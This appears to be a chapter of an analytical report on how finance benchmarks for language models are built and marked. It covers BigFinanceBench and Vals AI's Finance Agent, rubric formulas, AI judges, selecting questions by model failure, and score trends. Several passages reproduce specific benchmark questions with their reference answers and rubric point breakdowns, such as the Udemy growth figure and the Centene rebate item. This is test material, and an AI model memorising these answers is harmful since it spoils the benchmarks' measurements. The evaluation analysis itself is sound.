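Not all jobs can be split into parts with fixed answers, either. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied one of the simplest parts of an investor's day, picking out the documents that matter for a decision. They found that even this task depends on small, repeated judgements that are surprisingly difficult for language models. To test this skill, a benchmark author would still need an expert to decide which documents matter.

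### When a question has two right answers

Vals AI also requires a single correct answer in Finance Agent v2, with "no room for competing interpretations". But its questions must depend on unstated industry knowledge, so Vals AI expects the model to know the convention where BigFinanceBench would write an assumption into the question. The two requirements are compatible only if the industry has one convention and everyone applies it to the question in the same way.

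One of its published examples concerns Centene, a US health insurer. US insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, generally 80% for individuals and small groups and 85% for large groups, and pay customers a rebate if they spend less. The share they spend is called the medical loss ratio. The question is whether Centene had to pay a rebate in 2025 or 2020, which year it came closer to owing one if it paid none in either year, and what its ratios were.

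The answer key treats Centene as a single insurer. On that reading, Centene owed no rebate because it spent 86.2% of premiums on care in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, both above 85%, and it came closer to owing one in 2020. The question's wording gives this reading some support, since it refers to "the company", requires one ratio for each year, and includes a follow-up that makes sense only if the answer is no.

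Insurers calculate rebates separately for each state and plan, so a company can meet the minimum-spending rules overall and still owe money to some customers. An accountant's report published by Virginia's Medicaid agency, DMAS, takes the same approach, examining one health plan's medical loss ratio under federal rules. The model found that a Centene subsidiary had paid $87.5 million in rebates to Missouri policyholders in September 2025, and that Centene's balance sheet showed money owed under the minimum-spending rules at the end of both years.

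The model answered both readings of the question, yes for individual plans and no for the company as a whole. It also got the ratios and the closer year right. It scored 60 out of 100, missing the two checks for stating that Centene owed no rebate in 2025 and none in 2020. It had stated this for the company as a whole, so the AI judges must have treated its "yes" as the answer.

The model's interpretation of the question is at least as good as the answer key's. Someone who asks whether an insurer had to pay its policyholders a rebate would want to know that it paid them $87.5 million. The question needed to state one more assumption, for example "treating Centene as a single plan with an 85% minimum". Adding it would have left only one right answer, but the question would no longer have tested knowledge of how rebates work, which was the most useful part of the model's answer.

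### What the stated assumptions take away

Another BigFinanceBench question, a forecast, has this drawback. It concerns growth in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions, at the corporate arm of Udemy, an online-course company. This revenue was $527.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The model must assume that the business will keep 97% of its existing revenue over the next year, the share it currently keeps from large customers, and that new customers will add $25 million. The reference answer is growth of 1.74%.

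Udemy was keeping only 93% of revenue across all its corporate customers. At that rate, with the same $25 million from new customers, revenue would shrink by 2.3%. An analyst forecasting Udemy's revenue would spend most of their time deciding whether retention could rise from 93% to 97%. To answer the question, a model only has to find two figures and do the arithmetic, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned all 32 points in the run that Wang and colleagues published. Such assumptions affect a full valuation even more.

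Models often go wrong at the steps these instructions remove. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) gave models 21 private equity and investment banking tasks, each with about 19 files, that take a professional 27 hours on average. The rubrics also covered judgement. The leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have affected the decision and then didn't act on it. Supplying the inputs gives a model fewer chances to make the first mistake, and asking for a single figure leaves little room for the second. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model could handle the manager's original request.

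The answers also tend to be short as a result. In BigFinanceBench, 70% of the reference answers have 20 characters or fewer, and only 3.6% have 200 or more. Reaching them can take a lot of work, but they contain no recommendation. The ban on opinion questions also rules out asking whether to lend to Calder, whether its shares are worth buying or whether its debt is high.

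## Marking answers with rubrics and AI judges

A marker can compare "1.74%" with a reference answer in seconds, but the comparison doesn't show how the model got there. The model may have found the right filing, used the right definition and made a mistake in the last step, or it may have guessed. Benchmark makers therefore use several marking schemes, and an answer that earns most of the marks under one can earn none under another.

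### The formulas

The simplest scheme compares two numbers. If a is the model's answer and k is the reference answer, then

mark = 1 if |a − k| ≤ t × |k|, otherwise 0

where t is the tolerance. Setting t to 0 requires an exact match, and setting it to 0.01 accepts anything within 1%.

How much error a 1% tolerance allows depends on which figure the question asks for. The reference answer to the Udemy question in BigFinanceBench is that recurring revenue will grow by 1.74%, to $536.38 million. If the question asked for the revenue, a 1% tolerance would accept answers from $531.0 million to $541.7 million, or growth of 0.7% to 2.8%. Since it asks for the growth rate, the same tolerance would accept only 1.73%, 1.74% and 1.75%.

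Final-answer accuracy is the average of these marks over the whole benchmark:

final-answer accuracy = questions with a correct final answer ÷ all questions

In practice an AI judge usually decides whether the answer is correct, because models write sentences and may put "$23.7 billion" in several ways.

A rubric score also gives credit for the steps. If a criterion is worth w points, and m is 1 when the response meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score for a question with n criteria is

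rubric score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Wang and colleagues calculate this for each question and then average the questions. If they pooled the points from all questions instead, one BigFinanceBench question with 472 points would count about 12 times as much as the average question, which has 39.

The all-pass score is 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so it equals the product of the marks on the individual criteria, m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. Even a good model that meets each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently, meets all five only 59% of the time.

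Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) uses a scheme between the last two. Its experts flag some criteria as dealbreakers, meaning facts or numbers without which the answer is no use. The mark is

partial credit = D × rubric score

where D is 1 if the response meets every dealbreaker and 0 if it misses any of them. A response that gets the main figure right and omits a detail keeps most of its marks, and one that gets the main figure wrong loses everything.

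The leading model on 19 August scored 60.60% with partial credit and 50.88% when answers had to meet every criterion, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a software vendor's guide for buyers. Nearly ten points came from answers that met the essential criteria but missed a lesser one. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 69.47% on the current version of the benchmark, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*.

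### Rules for writing criteria

Rogo gave BigFinanceBench's rubric writers five rules for their criteria. The table illustrates the rules with bad criteria for a question about Calder Pumps.

| Rule | What it requires | A criterion that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | A yes-or-no verdict | "Explains the restructuring costs well" |
| Precise | The exact value and period | "Finds Calder's net income" |
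| Atomic | A single concept | "Finds debt of $400 million and cash of $100 million at the end of 2025" |
| Self-contained | No need to read any other criterion | "Adds the figure above to 2025 net income" |
| Weighted | 1 to 10 points, with a meaningful share for the final answer | One point for the ticker symbol and one for the value per share |

The rules suit an AI judge, which can check each line separately. They also make partial credit fairer. For a question about a five-year growth rate, the atomic rule requires separate lines for the inputs, the formula and the result, so a model that finds the right figures but divides incorrectly still gets credit for the figures.

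Some rubric lines don't follow the rules. One line of the Spotify rubric covers the severance terms of three executives at once, so a response that gets two of them right earns no points for that line. A line in the Dayforce rubric refers to "this amortization of intangibles", which makes sense only after reading the line before it. Another gives two points for concluding that more searching is necessary, although an analyst who opened the right filing first would have no reason to write that.

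A rubric's weights matter as much as its wording. In the Spotify rubric, naming five executives earns five points, the same as giving the final total of $23.7 billion. In the Udemy rubric, the final answer is worth almost a third of the points.

Bigeard and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach to splitting for the first Finance Agent benchmark. They told the language model that drafted their checks to keep related facts together, and not to write a separate check for a calculation if the question asked only for its result. The checks therefore test the answer's content and give no credit for a sound method that produces a wrong number. Keeping related facts together does help catch responses that contain every fact but connect them wrongly, which finely split checks can miss.

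### One question under every scheme

The paper's main table lists nine criteria for the Udemy question that add up to 30 points, but it gives the total as 32. The difference comes from the criterion for growth of $9.18 million, which is worth one point in that table and three in the appendix. The appendix must be right, since a model that met all nine criteria received 32 points.

The next table marks three invented responses:

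- The first uses the wrong retention rate, 93%, which is Udemy's figure for all its corporate customers. Its method is otherwise correct, and it concludes that revenue will shrink by 2.26%.
- The second does everything right until it reaches 1.742%, which it rounds up to 1.75%.
- The third gives only the answer, 1.74%, with no visible working.

| Criterion | Points | 93% retention | Rounded to 1.75% | 1.74%, no working |
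|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current revenue is $527.20m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large-customer retention is 97% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiplies revenue by large-customer retention | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Retained revenue is $511.38m | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| New customers add $25m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds new customers to retained revenue | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Next year's revenue is $536.38m | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Revenue grows by $9.18m | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
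| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 22 | 10 |

The other schemes give very different results for the same responses. The last row assumes that the author flagged only the final answer as a dealbreaker.

| Scheme | 93% retention | Rounded to 1.75% | 1.74%, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Match within 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rubric score | 12.5% | 68.8% | 31.3% |
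| All-pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Partial credit with dealbreaker | 0% | 0% | 31.3% |

No investor would act differently on 1.75% than on 1.74%, but exact match marks the rounding slip wrong, just as it does a forecast that revenue will fall. The rubric gives these two responses clearly different scores. A 1% tolerance would accept 1.75% but still reject "1.7%", which is 2.3% away from the reference answer.

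The rubric gives less credit to a response that uses the wrong retention rate than its purpose might suggest. This one mistaken input loses the response 28 of the 32 points, because the lines that follow require exact values it can no longer produce. Even the line for multiplying by the retention rate is open to interpretation. It mentions the large-customer rate, so only a lenient marker would give the two points, which would raise the score from 12.5% to 18.8%.

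Schoolteachers often give marks in such cases for correct working, even when it uses a wrong number. The self-contained rule makes that difficult, because the judge would have to carry the wrong number from one line to the next. A low score is still defensible here, since the response gets the direction of the change in Udemy's revenue wrong, but it isn't evidence that the model can't do the arithmetic.

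The response without working may have come from a model that did every step correctly but didn't show it, and Rogo's judges see only the visible record. Even in Claude Opus 4.7's full-mark run, the calculation never printed the retained revenue of $511.38 million. The model got those five points because its final answer included the figure. Without it, a strict judge would have given the run 27 points, or 84%, and the run would have failed the all-pass test despite reaching the correct result.

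Choosing the dealbreakers also takes judgement. If the author had made the 97% retention rate a dealbreaker instead of the final answer, the response with the rounding error would have kept its score of 68.8%, and the one that showed no working would have dropped to zero.

### What the schemes show about the models

Wang and colleagues tested ten models on BigFinanceBench, running each question three times. The table ranks the models by final-answer accuracy and shows how much higher their rubric scores were.

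| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Rubric score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 44.3% | 58.8% | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.5% | 58.8% | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.4% | 58.5% | 20.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 35.7% | 54.9% | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9% | 40.7% | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 30.0% | 47.3% | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.6% | 45.2% | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.2% | 43.0% | 16.8 |
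| Gemma 4 31B | 20.8% | 34.7% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.6% | 22.3% | 15.7 |

These are results from the spring. By 3 August, the leader of Rogo's live ranking had a rubric score of 67.1% and a final-answer accuracy of 53.4%, according to AllMind.

Rubric scores average about 16 points higher than final-answer accuracy. Rogo attributes the gap to near misses, in which a model finds the right filings and follows the right logic but makes a small arithmetic or copying error at the end. Near misses probably explain part of the gap, but a model also earns points for easy early steps on questions it never came close to solving, as the Spotify rubric shows. The average gap doesn't distinguish between these cases.

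Rubric scores and final-answer accuracy put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are one exception, with almost identical rubric scores but different accuracy. The other three all involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores lower than Qwen 3.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on the rubric but higher on final answers.

Gemini Flash scores 2.3 points higher than Gemini Pro on the rubric but 8.7 points lower on final-answer accuracy. Rogo attributes this to Pro often giving confident answers without completing the process, while Flash works through it more methodically.

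The paper's diagnostics suggest that part of the swap may come from the step limit rather than from how carefully either model reasons. Flash used up its 50 steps without submitting an answer in 34% of its runs. An unfinished run can still earn rubric points for the figures it found, but it has no final answer to mark. If all of those runs counted as wrong, Flash was right in about 40% of the rest, which is better than Pro's overall 34.9%. This comparison favors Flash, since it probably ran out of steps on the harder questions.

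Wang and colleagues also sorted the criteria into retrieving figures, defining measures and calculating. As the Udemy example shows, a model that starts with the wrong input loses the calculation points too, which misleadingly makes calculation look like models' weakest skill.

To remove this effect, they looked only at runs in which a model had earned every retrieval and definition point. In those runs, nine of the ten models earned between 84.1% and 87.6% of the calculation points. They left GPT-5.4 Mini out of the detailed comparison because it rarely earned all the retrieval and definition points and was an outlier when it did. The number of such runs varied much more, from 181 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 444 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Comparing models on the same questions gave a similar result, and the best and worst of the nine differed by 5.1 points.

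Most of the differences between models therefore arise before the arithmetic. Hahn and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepFinance's much longer tasks. However, a run qualifies only if the judges can see each step, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have the fewest qualifying runs partly because it shows less of its work. That would also fit its relatively good final answers.

The experiment doesn't support Rogo's stronger conclusion that much of the variation in accuracy originates "upstream of the model itself". Every model had the same tools and instructions, so the differences in how often they found the right inputs must come mainly from the models. Rogo also sells the kind of software that surrounds a model, so it has an interest in presenting that software as important.

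### Whether the AI judge is right

A program can check whether 1.75 is within 1% of 1.74, but it can't easily tell whether a paragraph gives the right reasons for a rise in profit, so benchmark makers leave that to AI judges. The judges also make mistakes. Bigeard and colleagues worried mostly about judges rejecting correct answers, which they say is the more common error.

Bigeard and colleagues also faced the opposite problem. A response could pass all five checks on Carvana's gross profit per car and then conclude that the company had become less profitable. To catch this, they added a contradiction check, in which the judge looks for any conflict between the response and the expert's whole answer. They argue that language models are typically more reliable at spotting a contradiction between two texts than at confirming that the texts agree on everything. But the check relies on the expert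 being right, so it would also flag a response that corrects a mistake in the expert's answer.

The wording of a correct answer can also affect its mark. The response about Centene's rebates that covered both readings of the question scored 60. Another response that Vals AI has published scored 100. It opens with "No" for the company as a whole and mentions the $294 million owed on individual plans in a note. The main difference was which reading came first. The 60 is also odd because the first response missed both checks for a direct answer to the question, so Vals AI apparently hadn't made either of them a dealbreaker.

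In the second version of Finance Agent, a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks every response. A jury helps if the judges make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A jury helps much less when a check is ambiguous, because all three judges may misread it in the same way.

Comparing an AI judge with human experts is a better test, and Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *SECQUE*, did this for a Microsoft benchmark of 565 questions about company filings. GPT-4o marked each response 0 (wrong), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct), and did so five times. The five marks add up to S, a number from 0 to 10, and the final mark is

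2 if S ≥ 6, 1 if S is 4 or 5, and 0 if S < 4

The five marks for a response never differed by more than one, so a single 2 among four 1s is enough for full marks.

Financial experts then marked 124 responses to 62 questions. They agreed with 90.5% of the judge's "correct" marks, and the judge gave that mark to 80% of the responses that the experts accepted. Across all three marks (correct, partly correct and wrong), the judge matched the experts 75% of the time. It was good at identifying fully correct answers but worse at telling partly correct ones from wrong ones, so a score that gives half marks is less reliable than one that counts only correct answers.

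Ben Yoash and colleagues chose questions on which several automated judges had disagreed, so the judge should match the experts more often on ordinary questions. But they also picked the thresholds of 6 and 4 because these gave the best match with the experts on the same 124 responses, so the match would probably be a little worse on new ones. The thresholds didn't add much, since GPT-4o matched the experts 71% of the time when asked only once.

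Changing the judge model had a larger effect. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 46.5% of the responses that the experts accepted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 86%, more than GPT-4o, but was also more likely to accept bad ones.

BigFinanceBench uses two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and averages their marks. Wang and colleagues measure how well the two agree using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

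kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the judges mark whether the final answer is correct, their kappa is between 0.952 and 0.973 for all ten models. Opus 4.7 is at the lower end of that range, and the judges disagree on only about 2% of its answers. Such high agreement isn't surprising, because most of the reference answers are a single number.

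The judges agree less about the steps, where they have to search a long record for evidence of each one. Claude gives all three leading models higher rubric scores than Gemini does, by 0.9 points for Sonnet 4.6, 1.9 for Opus 4.7 and 5.3 for GPT-5.5. The published averages and these gaps imply roughly the following scores from each judge alone.

| Model | Average of both judges | Claude alone | Gemini alone |
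|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 59.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 59.0% | 58.1% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first with Claude as the judge and third with Gemini. Claude was more generous to OpenAI's model than to any other, including Claude, although a judge might be expected to favour its own company's models. Either Claude gives GPT-5.5 credit for steps it didn't take, or Gemini misses steps it did take.

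Two AI judges can make the same mistake, so neither their agreement nor the average of their marks can show which of these is true. Wang and colleagues checked samples by hand for systematic errors, but the kappa values only compare one AI judge with another. Having experts mark a few hundred of the disputed criteria for GPT-5.5 would probably settle the question. Until then, the rubric scores don't show which of the three leading models is best.

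## Making questions difficult for the right reasons

Harder questions can help separate leading models that score within a fraction of a point of one another. But scores will also fall if a question asks for 40 figures at once, leaves out an assumption or has a wrong reference answer, so a low score is only informative if the models failed at something analysts are paid to do well.

### What makes a question hard

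For Finance Agent v2, Vals AI wanted questions that draw on several filings, depend on details in footnotes and require knowledge of industry conventions that the questions don't state. Long calculations and missing information can also make a question hard.

Questions that need many documents give a model more chances to pick the wrong one. By late October, the best score in version 2 was 81.8% on general quantitative questions and 52.0% on comparables, which draw on several companies' filings. Comparables also depend on footnotes and conventions, so the number of documents can't explain the whole gap.

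Difficulty also depends on the kind of document. In BigFinanceBench, Wang and colleagues found that the better models scored 6 to 9 points lower on questions based on 8-Ks than on those based on 10-Ks. Every 10-K has much the same layout, while an 8-K can report almost any event.

Questions that depend on footnotes are harder in a way that reflects an analyst's job. Calder's restructuring costs recur in four consecutive years, but they look like a one-off to an analyst who hasn't read the notes.

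A question that relies on an unstated convention tests whether a model knows the industry. Some oil companies record the cost of an unsuccessful well as an expense at once, and others spread it over years. To compare them, analysts often add exploration costs back to EBITDA. A question about oil company takeovers can reasonably require a model to know this. But a convention may be less settled than the question writer thinks, as with Centene's rebates.

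Long calculations are hard because mistakes accumulate. In BigFinanceBench, even when models had every input right, they scored about 50 points lower on the calculation steps of a hard question (the 90th percentile of difficulty) than on those of an easy one (the 10th). This difference is ten times the gap between the best and worst of the nine models compared. Harder arithmetic therefore lowers every model's score but does little to show which model is better.

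A question may lack information because the company doesn't publish it. Calder, for example, may not disclose the profit margin on its spare parts, so the analyst has to estimate it from a competitor's accounts and say so. Such gaps are common in real work, and Hahn and colleagues built DeepFinance partly to test whether models make sound assumptions and choose well between conflicting sources. But information can also be missing because the question's writer left out an assumption, and a model can then lose marks only because it didn't guess that assumption.

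### Depth against stacked lookups

Wang and colleagues accepted questions that were hard because of "depth of reasoning", meaning that they required specialist knowledge, a method with several steps or professional judgement. They rejected "stacked simplicity", in which a question repeats one simple lookup across many companies or periods.

A stacked question might ask for the 2025 revenue of Calder and 39 competitors. If a model finds each figure 98% of the time, it gets all 40 right only 45% of the time. A trainee could do every part of the question, even though it looks very hard, and a firm could avoid most of the mistakes by running each lookup twice.

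One of the accepted examples is to remove Ford Credit from Ford's ratio of enterprise value to EBIT. Ford Credit is the carmaker's lending arm. It borrows money to lend to car buyers and dealers, and its debt is most of the group's total. Suppose a similar carmaker has these figures:

| $ billion | Whole group | Lending arm | Car business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of shares | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Debt | 140 | 120 | 20 |
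| Cash | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Enterprise value | 162 | 138 | 24 |
| EBIT | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Enterprise value ÷ EBIT | 16.2 | – | 3.0 |

A model that uses the group's figures gets 16.2, which makes the carmaker look far more expensive than a rival without a lending arm. If it removes only the lending arm's debt, it gets (50 + 20 − 28) ÷ 10 = 4.2. To get 3.0, it must also remove the lending arm's profit and the part of the share price that investors pay for the lending arm. Every figure is easy to find once the analyst knows it matters.

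Another accepted question explains a change in a hospital's revenue. Revenue is the number of days on which beds were available, multiplied by the share of those days that were occupied and by the revenue per occupied day. Suppose these go from 100,000 days, 60% and $2,000 to 110,000 days, 65% and $2,100. Revenue rises from $120 million to $150.15 million, and the increase of $30.15 million has four parts:

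- $12 million from the extra available days, at the old occupancy and rate
- $11 million from higher occupancy, at the new number of available days
- $6 million from the higher rate, on the old number of occupied days
- $1.15 million from charging the higher rate on the 11,500 additional occupied days

Wang and colleagues call the last part the rate-volume covariance. It can't be attributed to the rate or the volume alone, and if a model omits it, the parts of its breakdown won't add up to the total.

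Answer keys for deep questions are also more likely to be wrong. In the hospital example, an analyst who measures the effect of occupancy before the effect of the extra days gets $10 million and $13 million instead of $11 million and $12 million. Both splits are correct, so the question has to specify the order. A question about the 40 revenue figures would have only one correct answer.

The distinction between depth and stacking is not very clear either. A third accepted example requires adding up the shares held by a company's non-employee directors, which is mostly a series of small lookups, but it takes skill to know whom to leave out. One of Vals AI's questions for version 2 requires ranking the large US banks by their spare capital, which means repeating a calculation for each bank.

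Some stacked questions may be worth keeping, because junior analysts often fill in tables of 40 companies, and one wrong figure can change a valuation. Without these questions, a firm can't use the benchmark to judge whether a model is reliable enough for this tedious work. Their scores should be reported separately, though, because a model that gets one lookup in 50 wrong needs a different fix from one that doesn't understand Ford Credit.

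### Keeping only the questions that models fail

BigFinanceBench accepted only questions that Rogo's own agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had got wrong, and each question's writer had to describe how these systems had failed.

This filter is easy to apply and makes the benchmark hard by design, but it also keeps questions whose answer key is wrong, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key. If the models answer 60% of the 900 sound questions correctly, the filter removes 540 of them and keeps 360. It also keeps all 100 questions with a wrong key, assuming that no model happens to give the same wrong answer. The share of questions with a wrong key rises from 10% to 22% (100 of 460).

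In general, if w is the share of wrong keys among the candidates and p is the share of sound questions that the models answer,

share of wrong keys after filtering = w ÷ (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

The problem grows as models improve. The last column of the table shows the results if a second expert finds and removes 80 of the 100 wrong keys.

| Sound questions the models answer | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys | Share after a second expert's check |
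|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 60% | 360 | 100 | 22% | 5% |
| 85% | 135 | 100 | 43% | 13% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% | 31% |

These rates are only an illustration, and nothing suggests that a tenth of BigFinanceBench's draft keys were wrong. But they show how a filter could leave a benchmark with so many wrong keys that it looks unsaturated. If 43% of the keys were wrong, an analyst who never made a mistake would score 57%, and readers might take that for the limit of current models.

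The best defence against wrong reference answers is to have another expert redo the calculation, as BigFinanceBench's reviewers did for every question after it passed the filter. Writing down how the systems failed probably helps too, because a question's author who has to explain a model's mistake may discover that the model was right.

This defence depends on how independent the reviewers were. They also checked the rubric, which contains the answer, so they knew which figure to expect. For 19% of the questions, the logs show only a brief approval, such as "looks good", although Wang and colleagues say that some of these lines condense longer exchanges. They also say that as authors got used to the format, review became less of a quality control and more of a sign-off by a second expert. But review needs to become stricter as models improve, because wrong keys then make up a larger share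 of the questions that reach the reviewer.

Reviewers could use model answers to decide which questions to recheck. If three systems from different companies give the same figure and the answer key has a different one, the question deserves a third look.

Chance also affects which questions are selected as hard. A model may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so a single failure is weak evidence that the question is hard. If two systems each answer a question correctly half the time, independently, both will fail it in a quarter of trials. The same systems will still average 50% on that question when the benchmark is run. Chance may explain part of GPT-5.5's 44.3% score on questions chosen for being too hard, and its improvement over the models used to choose them may explain another part.

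Filtering can also distort comparisons between AI developers. Questions kept because they stumped Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini may be easier for a model from another developer, whose weaknesses played no part in the selection. The rankings would then slightly favor that developer.

Some benchmark makers choose hard questions by their own judgement. For *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,112 tasks from recorded conversations between hedge fund analysts and kept 102 of them (2%), based on their own assessments of difficulty and a quality check by two independent reviewers. They don't describe model failure as a condition for keeping a task, so the arithmetic above may not apply. But they also don't explain how they assessed difficulty, so nobody else can repeat the selection or tell how the rejected tasks differ from those they kept.

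Hedge-Bench's low scores also come partly from its marking. A perfect answer has to cover every theme in the rubric and reconcile conflicting evidence, so a model can do a fair amount of the analysis and still fail. Every model gave perfect answers in fewer than 16% of attempts, but the best model averaged 1.92 points out of 4.

### Human time as a yardstick

Another measure of difficulty is how long the work takes a professional. Experts needed an average of 16.8 minutes per question in the 2025 Finance Agent Benchmark, according to Bigeard and colleagues. The tasks in Hahn and colleagues' DeepFinance take 27.1 hours on average, almost 100 times as long.

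Unlike the rate at which models fail a question, the time a person needs to answer it doesn't change when a better model comes out or increase when the answer key is wrong. It also gives a rough estimate of what a firm would save if a model did the work, which an accuracy score can't.

But a task can be slow for people without being hard for models. One question in the first Finance Agent benchmark is how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The expert searched EDGAR, opened two 10-Ks, found a table in each, added up three months of purchases and calculated the change, a fall of 79%. Most of the expert's time goes on opening and reading documents, which a model does in seconds. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, models did best on simple retrieval, which the company describes as easy but time-consuming for analysts.

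Long tasks can also consist of many ordinary ones. DeepFinance marks each task against an average of 84 criteria, so the professional spends about 19 minutes per criterion, close to the time for a whole question in the 2025 benchmark. Because the steps depend on one another and an early mistake can ruin hours of later work, meeting 84 criteria is harder than answering 84 separate questions, but it still isn't 100 times as hard as answering one.

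The scores also suggest that human time is a poor guide to difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led DeepFinance by meeting 57.6% of the criteria, and it scored 53.54% on the much shorter questions of Vals AI's version 2. If human time were a good guide, the score on DeepFinance's 27-hour tasks should be far lower. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because DeepFinance used the model's highest reasoning setting and its own harness, and version 2 gives no credit to an answer that misses a dealbreaker.

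A more practical problem is that long tasks take experts a long time to check. Answering all 537 questions of the 2025 benchmark once would take an expert about 150 hours, while redoing DeepFinance's 21 tasks would take about 570. Benchmarks of long tasks therefore tend to be small, and their makers will be tempted to skip the independent recalculation that protects against wrong answer keys. Small benchmarks also make it harder to tell whether differences in scores are meaningful. Hahn and colleagues could not statistically separate DeepFinance's top four configurations.

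### How Finance Agent's scores have changed

Finance Agent has gone through several versions since 2025. The best score has gone up, down and up again.

| Date | Version | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1 | o3 | 46.8% |
| 4 May 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| June 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.86% |
| 29 October 2026 | 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% |
| 19 November 2026 | 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

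Some of the 17.6-point rise in the first year may have come from changes to the test rather than improvements in the models. For version 1.1, at the start of 2026, finance experts checked the data again, and Vals AI replaced many relative dates, such as "last three quarters", with fixed ones. It also changed the search tool, gave models clearer instructions and had the AI judge mark each answer three times. Each change should remove some failures unrelated to financial analysis. Vals AI reran every model, so scores within version 1.1 are comparable with one another but not with the 46.8%.

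Version 2 was meant to be harder, and scores fell by 12 to 16 points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 64.37% to 51.51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 63.33% to 51.03%, and DeepSeek V4 from 60.39% to 44.08%. The questions now drew on more documents, but Vals AI also introduced the dealbreakers and tightened the tolerance for rounding, so that some answers which would have passed before now failed. The published totals don't separate the effect of harder questions from that of stricter marking.

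Progress on version 2 is easier to interpret because the test stayed the same. In less than six months, the best score rose from the low 50s, where Opus 4.7 started, to 65.40%. The hardest categories improved most. Between June and October, the best score rose from the low 20s to 49.8% on precedents and to 34.5% on financial modelling. One model reached 84.8% on earnings analysis, which leaves less room to measure further improvement.

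Vals AI usually retires a benchmark when it saturates. Its *Vals Index*, a weighted average of its tests in several industries, dropped the legal benchmark CaseLaw in May and the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified in August for this reason. Finance Agent v2 was still some way from saturation when version 2.1 replaced it in the index in October.

Version 2.1 of Vals AI's benchmark may be easier for most models than version 2. Of the models near the top of the 2.1 ranking, 24 also have a version 2 score, and 23 of them scored higher on 2.1. The average gain across all 24 was 6.9 points.

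| Model | Version 2 | Version 2.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.48% | 65.43% | +11.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% | 67.85% | +9.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.54% | 60.43% | +6.89 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 67.66% | +2.26 |
| Muse Spark Open | 61.34% | 60.66% | −0.68 |

The scores alone don't show whether the questions, the answer keys or the marking caused the increase. Some models may also have run with different settings. Muse Spark Open cost $0.77 a question on version 2 and $2.76 on version 2.1. The change was uneven enough to alter the ranking, and Muse Spark Open fell from third place to 28th.

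The top score rose from 65.40% in October to 69.47% in November. Gemini 4 Argon, the October leader, scored 2.3 points higher on the new version of the benchmark, so only the remaining 1.8 points, the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat it, could reflect a better model.

The top scores on version 2.1 were also close, with the first nine models within three points of one another on 19 November, although the leader still missed about 30% of the available credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.85% at $8.91 per question, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 67.54% at $0.18.

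## Testing whether a model finds the right figure

Vals AI dropped simple lookups from the second Finance Agent benchmark because models could already handle them. Several other benchmarks consist almost entirely of lookups, in which the model has to find a reported number, such as a company's inventories at the end of a year. These benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the searching the model has to do.

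### Why one figure can have several values

The question "What was Calder's revenue in 2025?" can have more than one answer, because companies choose their own accounting years, revise old figures and report the same quantity on more than one basis.

| Pitfall | Question | Figures a model might return |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal and calendar periods | Smith & Wesson's loss from a discontinued business in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 | The loss for the quarter that ended in April 2015 (right), or for the one that ended in December |
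| Restated figures | Calder's revenue for 2025, asked after it sells a division in 2026 | $800m in the 10-K for 2025, or $720m in the 10-K for 2026, which leaves out the division |
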